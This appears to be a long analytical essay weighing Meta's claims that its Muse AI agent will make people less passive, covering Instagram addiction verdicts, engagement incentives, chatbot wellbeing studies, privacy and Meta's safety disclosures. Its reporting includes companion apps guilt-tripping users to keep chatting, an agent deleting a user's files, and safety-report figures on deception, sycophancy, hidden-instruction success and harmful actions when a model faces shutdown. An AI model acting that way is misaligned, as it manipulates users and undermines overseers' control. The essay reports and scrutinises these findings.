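Wang raised the subject at an awkward time for Meta, hours after Zuckerberg had testified in Los Angeles in a trial over whether the company had designed Instagram to be addictive. Digital Watch lists Wang's keynote for 2 pm on 19 February, which was half past midnight in Los Angeles. Observer thought Wang was alluding to such criticism, though he mentioned neither the trial nor a similar lawsuit by the State of New Mexico.

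The plaintiff in Los Angeles was a 20-year-old woman whom the court called KGM and her lawyers called Kaley. Huamani and Ortutay (2026) report in *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable* that she started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine, and told the jury she was on social media "all day long" as a child. She said she had become addicted and that the addiction had worsened her mental health problems. She sued Meta, YouTube, TikTok and Snap, but the last two settled before the trial.

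American law generally protects internet companies from liability for what their users post, so Kaley's lawyers blamed the design of the apps, especially endless feeds, videos that play automatically and frequent notifications. The judge told jurors to ignore the content of the posts and videos Kaley had seen.

Her lead lawyer, Mark Lanier, used internal documents to argue that Meta had long wanted young people to spend more time on its apps. Michigan Public's *Zuckerberg grilled about Meta's strategy to target 'teens' and 'tweens'* (2026) describes one from 2020, which showed that 11-year-olds were four times as likely as older users to keep coming back to Facebook. Others contained goals for increasing the time 10-year-olds spent on Instagram, where the minimum age is 13. According to Good Morning America, Lanier also produced an email from about ten years earlier in which Zuckerberg aimed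 to increase the time people spent in the apps by 12% over three years. Documents from 2022, which Lanier attributed to Instagram head Adam Mosseri, described keeping people engaged as the app's "primary goal".

Zuckerberg said he didn't remember the context of one old email, and that Meta should build useful services that connect people with family and friends. Like Wang, he answered a question about targets with a statement of purpose. He answered more directly when he admitted that Meta had once set goals for time spent but said "we changed that". The documents from 2022, if Lanier described them fairly, suggest that engagement still mattered a great deal to Instagram after any such change.

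TechRepublic's *Zuckerberg Defends Instagram in Landmark Social Media Addiction Trial* also reports the argument that people are more likely to use something if they find it valuable. This is often true, but people also use things they wish they used less. A smoker who buys 20 cigarettes a day, for example, evidently wants them but may want to quit even more.

Meta's lawyers argued that Kaley's problems came from a turbulent home life and that none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause. But she only had to prove that the companies' negligence was a "substantial factor" in the harm, and on 25 March the jury decided it was. The jury also found that Meta and YouTube knew their design was likely to be dangerous for minors and failed to warn of the danger. Two of the 12 jurors consistently disagreed, but Kaley needed only nine to agree on each claim.

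The jury awarded her $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million as punishment. It found Meta 70% responsible, so the company's share would be about $4.2 million. ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reports that the judge refused to throw out the verdict or order a new trial, and that Meta filed a notice of appeal on 7 July. The company calls teenagers' mental health "profoundly complex" and says no single app can be held responsible for it.

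The verdict is better evidence about Meta's conduct than about how its apps affect most people. Jurors heard roughly a month of testimony and argument, but they had to assess the harm to one woman, whose childhood may have been unusual in several ways. Wider research is mixed. Scientific American mentions studies in which social media has an addictive effect roughly like gambling's, with young people especially vulnerable, and others in which moderate users have higher wellbeing than people who don't use it at all.

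### New Mexico and the other states

A New Mexico jury had ruled against Meta the day before, and most of the other states settled with it in August.

| Date in 2026 | Case | Result | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 March | New Mexico, jury | $375 million in penalties | Meta said it would appeal |
| 25 March | Kaley, Los Angeles | $6 million in total, shared with YouTube | Meta appealed in July |
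| 6 August | New Mexico, judge | $567 million more, plus new safeguards for minors | Meta said it would appeal |
| 26 August | 52 attorneys general | Settlement of about $17 billion to $18 billion if rivals join | A federal judge approved it the same day |
| Late October | Two teenagers, Los Angeles | Meta settled with both | The trial ended without a verdict |

The New Mexico jury found that Meta had knowingly damaged children's mental health and hidden what it knew about the sexual exploitation of children in its apps. Huamani and Schuettler (2026) report in *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* that the judge compared the company's platforms to factories and the psychological harm to pollution. He then limited users under 18 to 90 hours a month and ordered warnings and restrictions on AI chatbots. The limit averages three hours a day, which would still allow a lot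 of use. The order applies only in New Mexico, and the judge set no deadline for the changes.

The states' own trial began in Oakland, California, on 18 August, and Mosseri was one of the witnesses. Associated Press' *Instagram chief takes the stand in a trial pitting Meta against states* (2026) reports that a lawyer questioned him about how few young people used a feature that encourages them to take breaks, and that he objected to the emphasis on those numbers. Low use is a common problem with optional controls, because the people who most need a break may be the least likely to turn on a reminder.

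Meta settled the next day. It denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing, according to *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026). Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* reports that the judge questioned the lawyers on the details before approving the agreement.

Many of the new controls apply by default. Teenagers get two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram combined, and the apps block them from midnight to 6 am. A prompt interrupts them after every 15 minutes of continuous use. Meta will mostly mute notifications during school hours, and teenagers can turn off autoplay and choose a feed that isn't personalised by Meta's algorithms. The settlement therefore changes autoplay and notifications, two of the design features that Kaley's lawyers had blamed.

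*Attorney General Ellison secures sweeping measures from Meta to protect children* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026) calls the daily limit a "hard-cap". Meta (2026) says a teenager can turn it off with a parent's permission, and that direct messages don't count towards it. A busy parent may agree after repeated requests, so the limit's effect will depend on how many families keep it. An independent auditor will check Meta's compliance every year for five years.

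Meta also argued that its limits would work only if TikTok and YouTube adopted them, because teenagers who can't use one app "simply move to another". About 30% of the money depends on those two companies joining. The argument suits Meta, which would otherwise lose young users to its rivals, but it is probably right. It also applies to Wang's claim, because somebody whose AI agent reduced her time on Instagram would be just as passive if she watched YouTube instead.

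Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026) reports that thousands of lawsuits are pending against social media companies. The second Los Angeles trial would have tested the claims of two more young women, but Meta settled with both, and Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial* reports that Snap did the same on 2 November, during jury selection. Kaley's case therefore remained the only Los Angeles case to have produced a verdict. In October, another New Mexico judge imposed a $25 billion penalty on Meta for misleading users about privacy and hate speech, which has no bearing on addiction.

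None of these cases was about personal superintelligence. They mostly concerned children and feeds. Meta first offered the Muse agent only to adults, and the settlement's time limits don't apply to them.

### What Meta tells investors

Meta still presents more time in its apps to investors as a success, although Zuckerberg told the court that the company had dropped its old goals for time spent. On 30 July 2025, the day he published his letter on personal superintelligence, he told investors that better AI recommendations had raised time spent by 5% on Facebook and 6% on Instagram in that quarter. In October he reported another 5% for Facebook and 10% for Threads, Meta's text-based network. In January 2026, three weeks before Wang's speech, Meta said that Americans were watching Reels over 30% more than a year earlier.

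For somebody who uses Instagram for an hour a day, 6% is less than four minutes, which hardly amounts to addiction. People may also watch more because the videos have got better. But these figures show what Meta's recommendation systems achieve and what the company is proud of. Wang didn't mention them, though they were the most obvious evidence against the idea that Meta's AI makes people less passive.

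In September 2025 Wang had also announced Vibes, a feed of short AI-generated videos in the Meta AI app. Users can make their own videos or change other people's, and Meta presents the feed as a creative tool. Making a video is more active than watching one, but on most video services far more people watch than create.

Zuckerberg was more direct about the purpose when he spoke to investors that October. He said that social media had first shown people posts from friends, then added posts from professional creators, and that AI would now add another huge body of content. He also said people were coming back to Vibes and its use was growing every week. Wang was in charge of the AI for both this feed, which gives people more to look at, and an agent that is supposed to get them away from their screens.

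Goldman found the same expectation among analysts in August 2025, before either product existed. Daniel Newman of the Futurum Group liked Meta's prospects because it was using AI to gain daily users. Meta makes almost all its money from advertising, so investors had good reason to watch how many people used its products each day.

### Can Meta want both?

Meta's best answer is that people use different products for different things. Somebody can have an agent renew her insurance in the morning and watch cooking videos in the evening, and be glad of both. In his letter, Zuckerberg said he expected people to spend less time in productivity software and more time "creating and connecting". On this view, Meta wants to eliminate the hours people don't enjoy and improve the ones they do.

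Meta can also achieve both aims at once, because so much of the work an agent takes over is done on a screen. Radochia, the collector who tested Muse, used to search eBay for about 30 minutes a night. If he now spent 20 of those minutes on Reels and 10 in the garden, his total screen time would fall by 10 minutes while his time in Meta's apps rose by 20. Meta could truthfully tell the public that screen time was falling and investors that use of its apps was rising.

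However, that would be a poor result by the standard Wang set in New Delhi. He promised to make people more active, and spending 20 minutes searching for a rare camera is more active than watching whatever comes next in a feed. Meta employs highly skilled engineers to get people to spend some of their free time on Instagram.

The connections between Meta's products also matter. Muse can make a grocery list from a saved Instagram video, which may be exactly the kind of help Wang had in mind, since it's more useful for a video to help someone make dinner than to lead them to another video. The feature might equally give users a reason to look through more videos. Which effect is larger depends on how people use the feature, and that can't be determined from Meta's description of it.

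The strongest point in Wang's favour is that the published tests Meta uses to develop the agent, such as FocusBench, measure whether a model finishes a task. A model that kept users chatting for an hour about a party would do badly on them if it never booked the room. That makes Muse quite different from a feed, which has no task to finish. But these tests don't show how Meta judges the product once people are using it. If the team's success depends on how often people open Muse each day, Muse may start sending messages that users don't need.

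### What chatbots do to people

Chatbots have been in wide use for longer than personal agents, and researchers have run several randomised trials of them. In these trials, researchers randomly assign people to different versions of a chatbot, so a difference between the groups is unlikely to come from who is in them.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu, Danry and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the largest such studies. The researchers asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT every day for four weeks. Some typed, while others talked to a ChatGPT voice that was either neutral or more engaging. The researchers also had some participants discuss personal matters, some impersonal ones and some whatever they liked.

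The version of the chatbot people used made only a modest difference. Voice versions at first seemed better than text at reducing loneliness and dependence, but the advantage shrank among heavy users. Personal conversations slightly increased loneliness compared with open-ended ones, but tended to reduce emotional dependence. The clearest pattern was that, in every group, people who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier and more dependent on it, and socialised less with other people.

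That last finding is less reliable than it looks, because the researchers didn't randomly assign how long people used ChatGPT. Heavy use may have made some people lonelier, but lonely people may also have had more reason to talk to a chatbot. And since everyone in the trial used a chatbot, we can't tell how they would have felt without one.

Other experiments have found benefits. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues (2025) gave half of 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or eating disorders access to Therabot, a therapy chatbot, for four weeks and put the others on a waiting list. Among people with depression, symptoms improved by roughly 0.85 standard deviations more with the chatbot, a large effect. Part of it may have come from getting any help at all, since the comparison group got none.

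A chatbot can also help people who are simply lonely. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas et al., 2025) found that talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. In another study, the companion continued to reduce loneliness over a week. These findings are the most direct support for Wang's contrast between an AI that helps people and a screen they only watch, although a week is too short to show whether people become dependent.

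The same research group examined 1,200 conversations in which users of popular companion apps said goodbye (De Freitas et al., *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, 2025). In 37% of them, the app tried to keep the user talking, for example by guilt-tripping them or hinting at something they would miss. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, such replies increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. Participants stayed mainly out of curiosity or anger, not enjoyment. So a chatbot, like a feed, can hold people's attention without giving them anything they value.

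These findings apply only partly to Muse. A user who asks an agent to find a plumber can put her phone away until it replies, so a successful agent might need very little of her time. Someone who wants company has no such stopping point. Long use of a companion might be a sign of loneliness, whereas long use of an agent might mean that it keeps getting stuck on login pages.

Some of the risks are similar, though. Muse has a name and an avatar, so it can seem like a companion too, and it contacts users unprompted. A notification that a restaurant has confirmed a table is useful, but six a day suggesting weekend plans would be closer to the design that Kaley's lawyers complained about. Wang also wants the agent to help people with their friendships, so some will probably confide in it, as people do with companion apps.

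An agent could also make people dependent in a way that has little to do with screens. If it remembers every birthday, chooses every present and writes every apology, its user might spend less time on her phone and still become worse at looking after her friends. Someone who measured only screen time would count this as a success.

### How to find out

A randomised trial could test Wang's claim fairly directly. Researchers could recruit 4,000 adults who wanted Muse, give it to half of them immediately and make the others wait six months. Everyone would first write down a few goals, such as running twice a week or organising a reunion. At the end of the six months, assessors who didn't know who had Muse would judge how many goals each person had achieved.

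The researchers would need to record total screen time on phones, computers and televisions, because a fall in time on Instagram means little if people have moved to YouTube, as Meta argued about teenagers. They should also separate watching feeds from other uses, since a video call with a grandmother is not what Wang meant by passive staring. To measure regret, participants could look at a record of their week and mark the time they wished they had spent differently.

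An older experiment shows that such a study is practical and that people don't always spend freed time as expected. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri, Eichmeyer and Gentzkow (2020) studied 2,743 Facebook users and paid some of them to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. Those who deactivated gained about an hour a day, and they spent some of it with friends and family but also watched more television alone. Their wellbeing rose by about 0.09 standard deviations, a small improvement. If an agent frees an hour a day, people will probably spend some of it watching television too.

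Wang would be right if people with the agent achieved more of their goals, watched feeds less and saw their friends at least as often. If they achieved more but also watched more, Muse would be useful, but "opposite" would be the wrong word. If they achieved no more and watched more, his critics would have been right to worry.

Meta could answer part of the question without waiting for a trial. Many Muse users connect their Instagram and Facebook accounts, so the company can presumably see whether they scroll more or less after they get the agent. Early users may not be typical, but Meta could reduce that problem by first offering Muse to a random selection of people, as technology companies often do with new features.

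Any user can also test Muse herself. She could tell it that she wants to spend only 20 minutes a day on Instagram, and ask it to turn off notifications, remind her when the time is up and suggest something else to do. Then she could ask for the same help with YouTube. An agent that works towards its user's goals should help equally well with both.

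## Do Meta's incentives make it responsible, as Wang argued?

Wang told his audience to "take us at our incentives". He said that Meta's AI had to be as safe and secure as people needed, and to help them in their lives, or "people simply won't use it", according to Digital Watch. Diners rely on the same kind of incentive when they eat at a restaurant without knowing anything about the owner, because a restaurant that gives people food poisoning soon loses its customers. But an assistant can be very helpful and still be unsafe, because it can misuse the information it has.

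For Wang's conclusion to follow, five things have to be true:

1. People will give intimate information only to an AI they trust.
2. They can tell whether it behaves well.
3. They can leave if it doesn't.
4. Losing them would cost Meta more than it could gain by behaving badly.
5. The people harmed are the ones who choose whether to use it.

All five are roughly true of food poisoning but less true of salt. Too much salt makes a restaurant's food tastier, and the diner can't connect her high blood pressure with any particular meal. Wanting her to come back gives the owner a good reason to keep the kitchen clean but very little reason to use less salt.

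### What Meta earns, and what it promised

Advertising brought in $63.06 billion, or 97.6%, of Meta's $64.60 billion revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to figures in Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026). Advertisers pay more when Meta can predict what somebody will buy, and an AI with information about a person's goals could help Meta make those predictions.

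Meta already uses one of its assistants this way. Roytburg (2025) reports that from 16 December 2025, conversations with Meta AI, the general chat assistant, would help determine the ads and recommendations people see. The data includes users' prompts, the replies, the actions users request and their feedback, according to *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* (Naidu, 2025). Someone who chats about hiking might see ads for hiking products. Visualping's *Meta Publishes Upcoming Update to Privacy Policy* says that Meta excludes sensitive topics and that users can adjust their ad preferences but can't fully opt out. Wang spoke in New Delhi two months after the change and didn't mention it.

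Meta made a different promise about the Muse agent. Axios reports that Muse has no ads, and Meta says it does not share "a person's conversations or the data in their VM" with its ad systems. The VM is the user's virtual machine, so the promise covers connected emails and files as well as chats.

| Information | Can Meta use it to choose ads? |
|---|---|
| Conversations with Meta AI | Yes, apart from sensitive topics |
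| Conversations with the Muse agent | No, under the promise |
| Emails, files and other data on the user's Muse machine | No, under the promise |
| Muse data that a user agrees to connect to Meta's ads | Presumably yes, once Meta offers this option |
| A purchase that a shop reports to Meta | Yes, and the Muse promise doesn't mention it |

The last row matters because Muse does a lot of shopping. ConductAtlas quotes a part of Meta's privacy policy that lets the company personalise ads with information from advertisers and other businesses about what people do elsewhere. If Muse buys a user hiking boots, Meta keeps the conversation away from its ad systems, but the shop may report the sale to Meta, and Instagram may then show her ads for hiking socks. This would depend on details such as which email address the shop has for her.

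The promise also doesn't cover training. Meta can use people's interactions with Muse to train its models unless they opt out. Muse gained hundreds of voices in November, and *Meta's Muse gains voice and avatars in the US* (Rijo, 2026) noted that Meta didn't say what happens to the recordings.

Meta could also revoke the promise, so The Next Web's *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent* calls it "a policy rather than a property of the system". The planned Confidential VM, which even Meta couldn't access, would be much stronger protection. In October Zuckerberg said it was coming "soon". Until it arrives, users depend on Meta keeping its word, which Wang said they wouldn't have to do.

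### Do people insist on trust?

In Meta's *Third Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), Zuckerberg told investors that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up the Muse agent in a month and a half. About a quarter of them used it on any given day. The most common use was shopping, with an average purchase of over $200. Zuckerberg also said that Plaid, which connects apps to bank accounts, had never seen such activity on another service.

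These people gave their email, calendars and bank details to a company that had settled with 52 attorneys general two weeks before the launch. They may have trusted Muse despite Meta's record, or they may have wanted help with their shopping and given very little thought to trust.

Zuckerberg's August essay gives another reason to doubt that people choose mainly on trust. PPC Land quotes his remark that people "always want to use the most advanced models", or the most advanced at a given cost, so even a two-month lead is "incredibly valuable". If he is right, a company gains by releasing a better model first. This could give it a reason to shorten safety testing, since a delay would lose customers immediately, while a flaw might never be discovered.

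But 10 million people are only about 0.3% of those who use Meta's apps every day. Many of the others may be staying away because they don't trust the company, and Meta needs them if Muse is to reach billions. This may be why it gave Muse much more privacy than Meta AI. People could use Meta AI without connecting a bank account, so Meta lost little by using their chats for ads. Muse is far less useful without that kind of access, so Meta had to offer better terms. This difference between the two products is the best evidence that Wang's argument is partly right.

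### Harms that users can't see

Some failures are obvious. Axios mentions Summer Yue, a Meta employee whose account of an agent deleting files from her Mac went viral. The agent was OpenClaw, not one of Meta's. A company whose agent regularly did this would quickly lose customers, as Wang said.

A biased recommendation is much harder to notice. Zuckerberg told investors that Muse would be free for most people and that Meta would earn a fee, which he expected businesses to pay, on transactions it helped bring about. Suppose a user asks for a restaurant for her mother's birthday, and Muse suggests one that pays a higher fee than an equally good, cheaper place nearby. The family enjoys the dinner, and although the user can check Muse's record of what it did, she would need to know about the other restaurant to see that anything was wrong.

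Meta could rank restaurants without considering the fees. It could also show the fee beside each suggestion so that users could judge for themselves. If it does neither, users will have to take Meta's word that its suggestions are neutral.

Fees also reward Meta for purchases, whether or not the purchases help the user. If the fee were 5%, Meta would earn $10 from a $200 coffee machine. For a user who wants to save money, Muse's best advice may be not to buy the machine, but Meta would then lose the $10.

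Wang could reply that users don't have to find every problem themselves, because journalists, researchers and public officials will find some and the publicity will drive people away. For example, on 23 November 2026 Montana's attorney general, Austin Knudsen, announced that he was leading a multi-state investigation of Muse. MadRobot's *Montana leads a multi-state probe into Meta’s Muse AI agent* (2026) says he was responding to reports that the agent compiles profiles of its users and may have revealed their private information, such as bank balances, to others. These are allegations, and Meta has 30 days to answer his demand for documents. If they are true, a user whose bank balance was shown to a stranger would probably never have found out by using Muse herself.

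The investigation supports Wang's reply only in part. As an attorney general, Knudsen can legally demand Meta's internal documents, which customers and competitors can't do. If he finds something, users may well leave, but they will have learned about it through consumer protection law.

### The cost of leaving

Switching personal AIs may be harder than switching restaurants, because the user may have to replace years of accumulated knowledge. After three years, an agent might have stored details of her friends' allergies, her mother's taste in music, which airline lost her luggage and how she likes to turn down invitations. A new agent would have to learn all this, and would probably make some of the same mistakes along the way.

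She could take some of it with her. The simplest way is to ask the old agent to write down everything it remembers, then give the text to the new one. She would have to trust the old agent to produce a complete list. That should work for plain facts such as Priya's peanut allergy, but less well for habits the agent has picked up from hundreds of small corrections, which it may not be able to put into words. She would also have to reconnect every account, set her permissions again and restart tasks such as a daily search for cheap flights.

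A formal right to move the data would help. In a disclosure for the Meta AI app, Meta says it "may allow" third parties to use readily available data when a user directs Meta to share it with them. That commitment is weak, and it applies to the app, not the Muse agent. For a real transfer, Meta would have to export Muse's memories in a format other agents can read, with the date and source of each memory.

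Zuckerberg told investors that among Muse's earliest users, retention seems to improve the longer they use it. The agent may be getting more useful as it learns about them. It may also be getting harder to leave, and some of the effect may come from dissatisfied people quitting early. Retention figures can't distinguish between these explanations. Meta could test whether difficulty leaving keeps people on Muse by letting a random group of users export everything to a rival with one click, and seeing how many more of them leave than other users.

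Meta faces more competitive pressure now than it may later, because Muse's users haven't had time to build up years of memory with it. That gives Meta a strong reason to treat people well while they are choosing an agent. The pressure will fall as they settle in, and it could fall further if Meta builds the network of "billions of Muses" that Zuckerberg described, in which agents get more done by working together. If a user's friends arranged all their dinners through that network, she might stay with Muse even if she disliked it, as people do with social networks their friends use.

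She also needs a better service to switch to. HNGN's *A coalition of state attorneys general is investigating OpenAI over ChatGPT* (2026) reports that a group of states was examining OpenAI's advertising and its handling of user data, and that the company was cooperating. If she left Meta to avoid advertising, she might find it again at OpenAI, the largest competitor. She could pay for an assistant without ads, but not everybody can afford one.

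### WhatsApp and the rival chatbots

Meta also controls WhatsApp, where people might use a competitor's assistant. In October 2025, WhatsApp changed the terms of its business service to ban companies whose main product there was a general-purpose AI assistant. The ban took full effect on 15 January 2026, and OpenAI and Microsoft withdrew ChatGPT and Copilot from the app. A shop or airline could still use AI to answer its own customers, but in most countries Meta's was the only general-purpose assistant available inside WhatsApp.

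Meta said that the chatbots strained systems it had built for other purposes, and that people could reach its competitors in many other ways. The second point is a good one, since installing the ChatGPT app takes a minute and hundreds of millions of people have done it.

In December 2025 Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend the terms while it investigated, and the European Commission opened its own case. On 9 February 2026, ten days before Wang's keynote, the Commission told Meta of its preliminary view that the ban appeared to break EU competition law. It said it intended to impose temporary measures because smaller companies might suffer lasting damage before it reached a final decision.

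Readmitting the other assistants might not restore competition by itself, because Meta could charge them without charging its own assistant. A person may send an assistant dozens of short messages a day, so even a fee of a few cents a message could make a free service impossible.

A determined user can get around all of this. The ban matters more for people who do most things in WhatsApp and would have tried a rival only because it was available there. Zuckerberg told investors that WhatsApp was becoming "an increasingly important platform for agents", and users can message Muse in it. Wang's argument depends on competitors being ready to take Meta's dissatisfied customers, but Meta was making those competitors harder to reach.

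### When does bad behaviour pay?

Suppose an AI company has a million users and makes a profit of $50 a year on each. It adds a feature that steers their purchases towards shops that pay the company commission. This earns the company another $4 a year per user but adds $10 a year to each user's shopping bill. The company's profit rises unless more than about 7.4% of its users leave, because 926,000 users at $54 each bring in the same $50 million as a million users at $50.

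How many leave depends on how many notice the harm and how many of those find it easy to switch.

| | Switching is hard: 10% of those who notice leave | Switching is easy: 80% of those who notice leave |
|---|---|---|
| Harm is hidden: 5% of users notice | 0.5% leave, profit rises by $3.7 million | 4% leave, profit rises by $1.8 million |
| Harm is visible: 60% of users notice | 6% leave, profit rises by $0.8 million | 48% leave, profit falls by $21.9 million |

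With these numbers, the feature loses the company money only if the harm is visible and switching is easy. When the harm is hidden and switching is hard, users together lose almost $10 million while the company gains less than $4 million.

Wang's argument is stronger under other assumptions. If the feature earned only $1 per user, the company would lose money once about 2% of its users left, so either visible harm or easy switching would be enough to deter the company. But his argument is weaker when the harm to each user is small. A user who discovers that she is losing $10 a year may sensibly do nothing, because she values the evening it would take to switch agents more than that. Market pressure is therefore weakest against small, hidden harms to people who are already settled with an agent, even when those harms add up to a lot of money.

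A real company would also have to consider its reputation, because publicity about the commissions could put off people who hadn't joined yet and damage its other products. Meta has a great deal to lose this way, but its recent results suggest that its users put up with a lot. The settlement over teenagers' mental health cost it $9.89 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about 43% of what its operating profit would otherwise have been. Over the year to September, the number of people using its apps each day rose by 3%, to 3.64 billion, and revenue rose by 26%.

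User numbers might have grown faster without the scandal, and many of the new users may live in countries where few people had heard of it. Wang could also say that people stay on Instagram because their friends are there, and that they don't yet have a similar reason to stay with an agent. Still, in this case most customers stayed, and the large financial cost came from the states.

Meta's plans for Muse should make each user more valuable to the company. Zuckerberg told investors that Meta's other apps already earn several hundred dollars a year from the average American who uses Muse, and that he expected Muse itself to earn even more over time. A company that stands to lose $400 a year has a stronger reason to keep a customer happy than one that stands to lose $50. But if $240 a year comes from shops rather than from a user's $20 monthly subscription, Meta has to please the shops as well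 as the user.

Subscriptions would suit Wang's argument best if paying users got stronger protection from commercial influence, or if most users paid, which Meta doesn't expect.

### People who never chose Meta's AI

Priya, the friend with the peanut allergy, may never have used Muse, but her friend's agent has a note about her health. If she isn't a customer, she can't take her business elsewhere, so the incentive Wang described doesn't directly protect her.

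Meta gets a good deal of information this way. Naidu reports that Facebook's revised policy also covers what other people tell Meta's AI about a user, including messages the user has sent them. If Priya texts a friend about her divorce and the friend pastes the text into Meta AI to ask for advice, Meta receives it. According to the section of the privacy policy that ConductAtlas quotes, Meta also receives information from other businesses, even about people who have no account. Knudsen's office has asked for documents about any profile that Muse creates "for every person in the user's life", which would include many people like Priya.

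Meta's glasses could also affect people who walk past someone wearing them, and those people have even less say than Priya. Law360's *Meta Faces Senate Inquiry Over AI Glasses Privacy Risks* reports that two Democratic senators are investigating allegations that the glasses capture sensitive images of bystanders without consent and that Meta uses those images to train AI.

Other harms to outsiders don't involve privacy, such as the gym classes that other members lost to the Australian user's agent. Agents also compete for restaurant tables, and Axios reports that the booking service Resy has said it will delete the accounts of people who use them. In both cases, a more effective agent could please its user while doing more harm to everyone else.

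Wang did say that Meta could lose "public trust" as well as customers, and the public includes people who don't use its AI. Users may also care about their friends, so if Priya objects to being in Muse's memory, her friend may delete the note, or stop using Muse if enough people complain. Objecting is most likely to work when the outsider knows what happened and knows the user personally. A stranger in the background of a video knows neither the user nor what happened.

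Laws can protect such people directly, by limiting what a company may store about them or by making it pay for the damage its agents do. In the same speech, Wang asked governments to avoid "patchworks of inconsistent regulations". He may be right that dozens of conflicting rules would be expensive to follow and would help nobody. But an investigation led by one American state is part of such a patchwork, and for now it is Priya's best chance of finding out what information Muse has about her.

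## Does Meta test and disclose its models as Wang said?

Wang supported his argument about incentives with a list of safety practices. He said Meta publishes model cards and evaluation data, checks its models for risks before release, monitors overall use afterwards and uses AI to help test other AI. According to Digital Watch's transcript, he also said the company builds new tests "for risks we haven't yet confronted". New tests matter because older ones may miss the dangers of a more capable model.

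### Meta's record when Wang spoke

In December 2025, shortly before the speech, the Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and elsewhere, scored developers out of 100 for the information they disclose. Meta scored 31, compared with 35 for OpenAI, 41 for Google, 46 for Anthropic and 95 for IBM. Meta had scored 60 a year earlier, but the researchers had since changed the criteria and the average score had also fallen. Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report* gives Meta a point for disclosing how it acquires training data, which includes public Instagram posts and people's interactions with Meta AI.

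The second rating, the AI Safety Index, comes from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to pause advanced AI development. Its panel of experts graded eight companies on risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, plans for controlling far more capable AI, governance and information sharing. Meta got a D, Google DeepMind got a C, and Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+. The institute's strong views about what companies should do may partly explain why no company scored above a C+, but they don't explain as well why Meta scored below the three rivals it most wanted to catch.

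Neither rating covers Muse Spark, so neither shows whether Meta has improved. But when Wang told his audience in February that "we're transparent about our models", Meta was below average on the best-known measure of transparency.

In April 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta's chatbots had engaged in sexual role-play with test accounts registered to minors. Meta called the tests manufactured, but it stopped Meta AI from doing this with minors' accounts. In August, Jeff Horwitz of Reuters obtained Meta's internal rules for acceptable chatbot behaviour. The rules, which Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff had approved, allowed "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, called those passages erroneous and removed them after Reuters asked about them.

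More testing might not have prevented this. Testers usually check whether a model follows the company's rules, so a chatbot that flirted with a 14-year-old could have passed. The rules themselves were wrong, and the people who approved them evidently didn't notice.

After the Reuters report, Meta also began training its chatbots not to have romantic conversations with teenagers or discuss suicide, self-harm or eating disorders with them. In October 2025 it announced parental controls for AI characters, which are chatbots with their own personalities. In January 2026 it said it would suspend teenagers' access to these characters until it had built a new version, though teenagers could still use Meta AI. Wang didn't mention any of this when he spoke a few weeks later, although it was the best-known recent failure of the safeguards he was describing. A judge in New Mexico evidently thought Meta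 needed to do more, since he ordered restrictions on its chatbots that August.

### The report on Muse Spark

Meta described its new approach to safety on 8 April 2026, the day it released Muse Spark. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* covers three kinds of catastrophic risk: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of control, where people can no longer direct, change or shut down an AI system. A model is high risk if releasing it could "substantially contribute" to one of the disasters Meta has identified. Meta may release such a model only with safeguards that reduce the risk to "moderate or lower".

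Meta promised in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) to publish a report on how each of its most advanced models performed, including "where our evaluations fell short". The first, the *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, runs to more than 150 pages. It is dated 28 April, 20 days after the model's release, although Meta had summarised the main findings on release day.

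Meta concluded that Muse Spark was probably high risk for chemical and biological weapons before safeguards were added. The safeguards make Meta AI refuse dangerous requests and help Meta detect people who keep making them. Meta rated the risk with these safeguards as moderate or lower. It gave the same rating for loss of control and for cyberattacks, the latter partly because Muse Spark was less capable in this area than its rivals.

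One of Meta's best results is less impressive than it looks. On BioTIER, a test of whether an AI refuses hazardous biology requests, Meta's system refused 98% of the time, compared with 95.4% for Claude Opus 4.6, 75.4% for GPT-5.4 and 59.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. But Meta tested its finished product, including its additional filters, and tested the other companies' models through their APIs, without the protections their apps may add. A fair comparison would use either the finished product or the bare model for every company.

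The results below are for the bare Muse Spark model. In every row, a lower figure is better.

| What Meta measured | Muse Spark | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts to get help with cyber misuse that succeeded | 9.0% | 59.0% | 31.7% | 32.8% |
| Deceptive answers | 1.6% | 1.2% | 0.3% | 25.7% |
| Sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user too readily) | 62.9% | 47.6% | 51.9% | 65.6% |
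| Hidden instructions that took effect on the first attempt | 11.7% | 2.0% | 0.2% | 3.0% |
| Personal details revealed in at least one wrong context | 78.3% | 5.1% | 82.9% | 24.9% |
| Harmful actions in staged conflicts, for example when the model faces being shut down | 47.7% | 0% | 0% | 51.4% |

Muse Spark did best on cyber misuse and had a low rate of deception, but its results in the last three rows are worrying for a company that wants to give everyone a personal agent. The test of personal details checks whether a model shares them only where they belong. For example, an agent writing to a restaurant should mention a guest's peanut allergy but not her divorce. In repeated tests, Muse Spark revealed more than three-quarters of the details somewhere they didn't belong. It also included 72.7% of the details that a task did require, more than GPT-5.4 or Gemini, so part of the problem was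 that it tended to include details whether or not the task required them.

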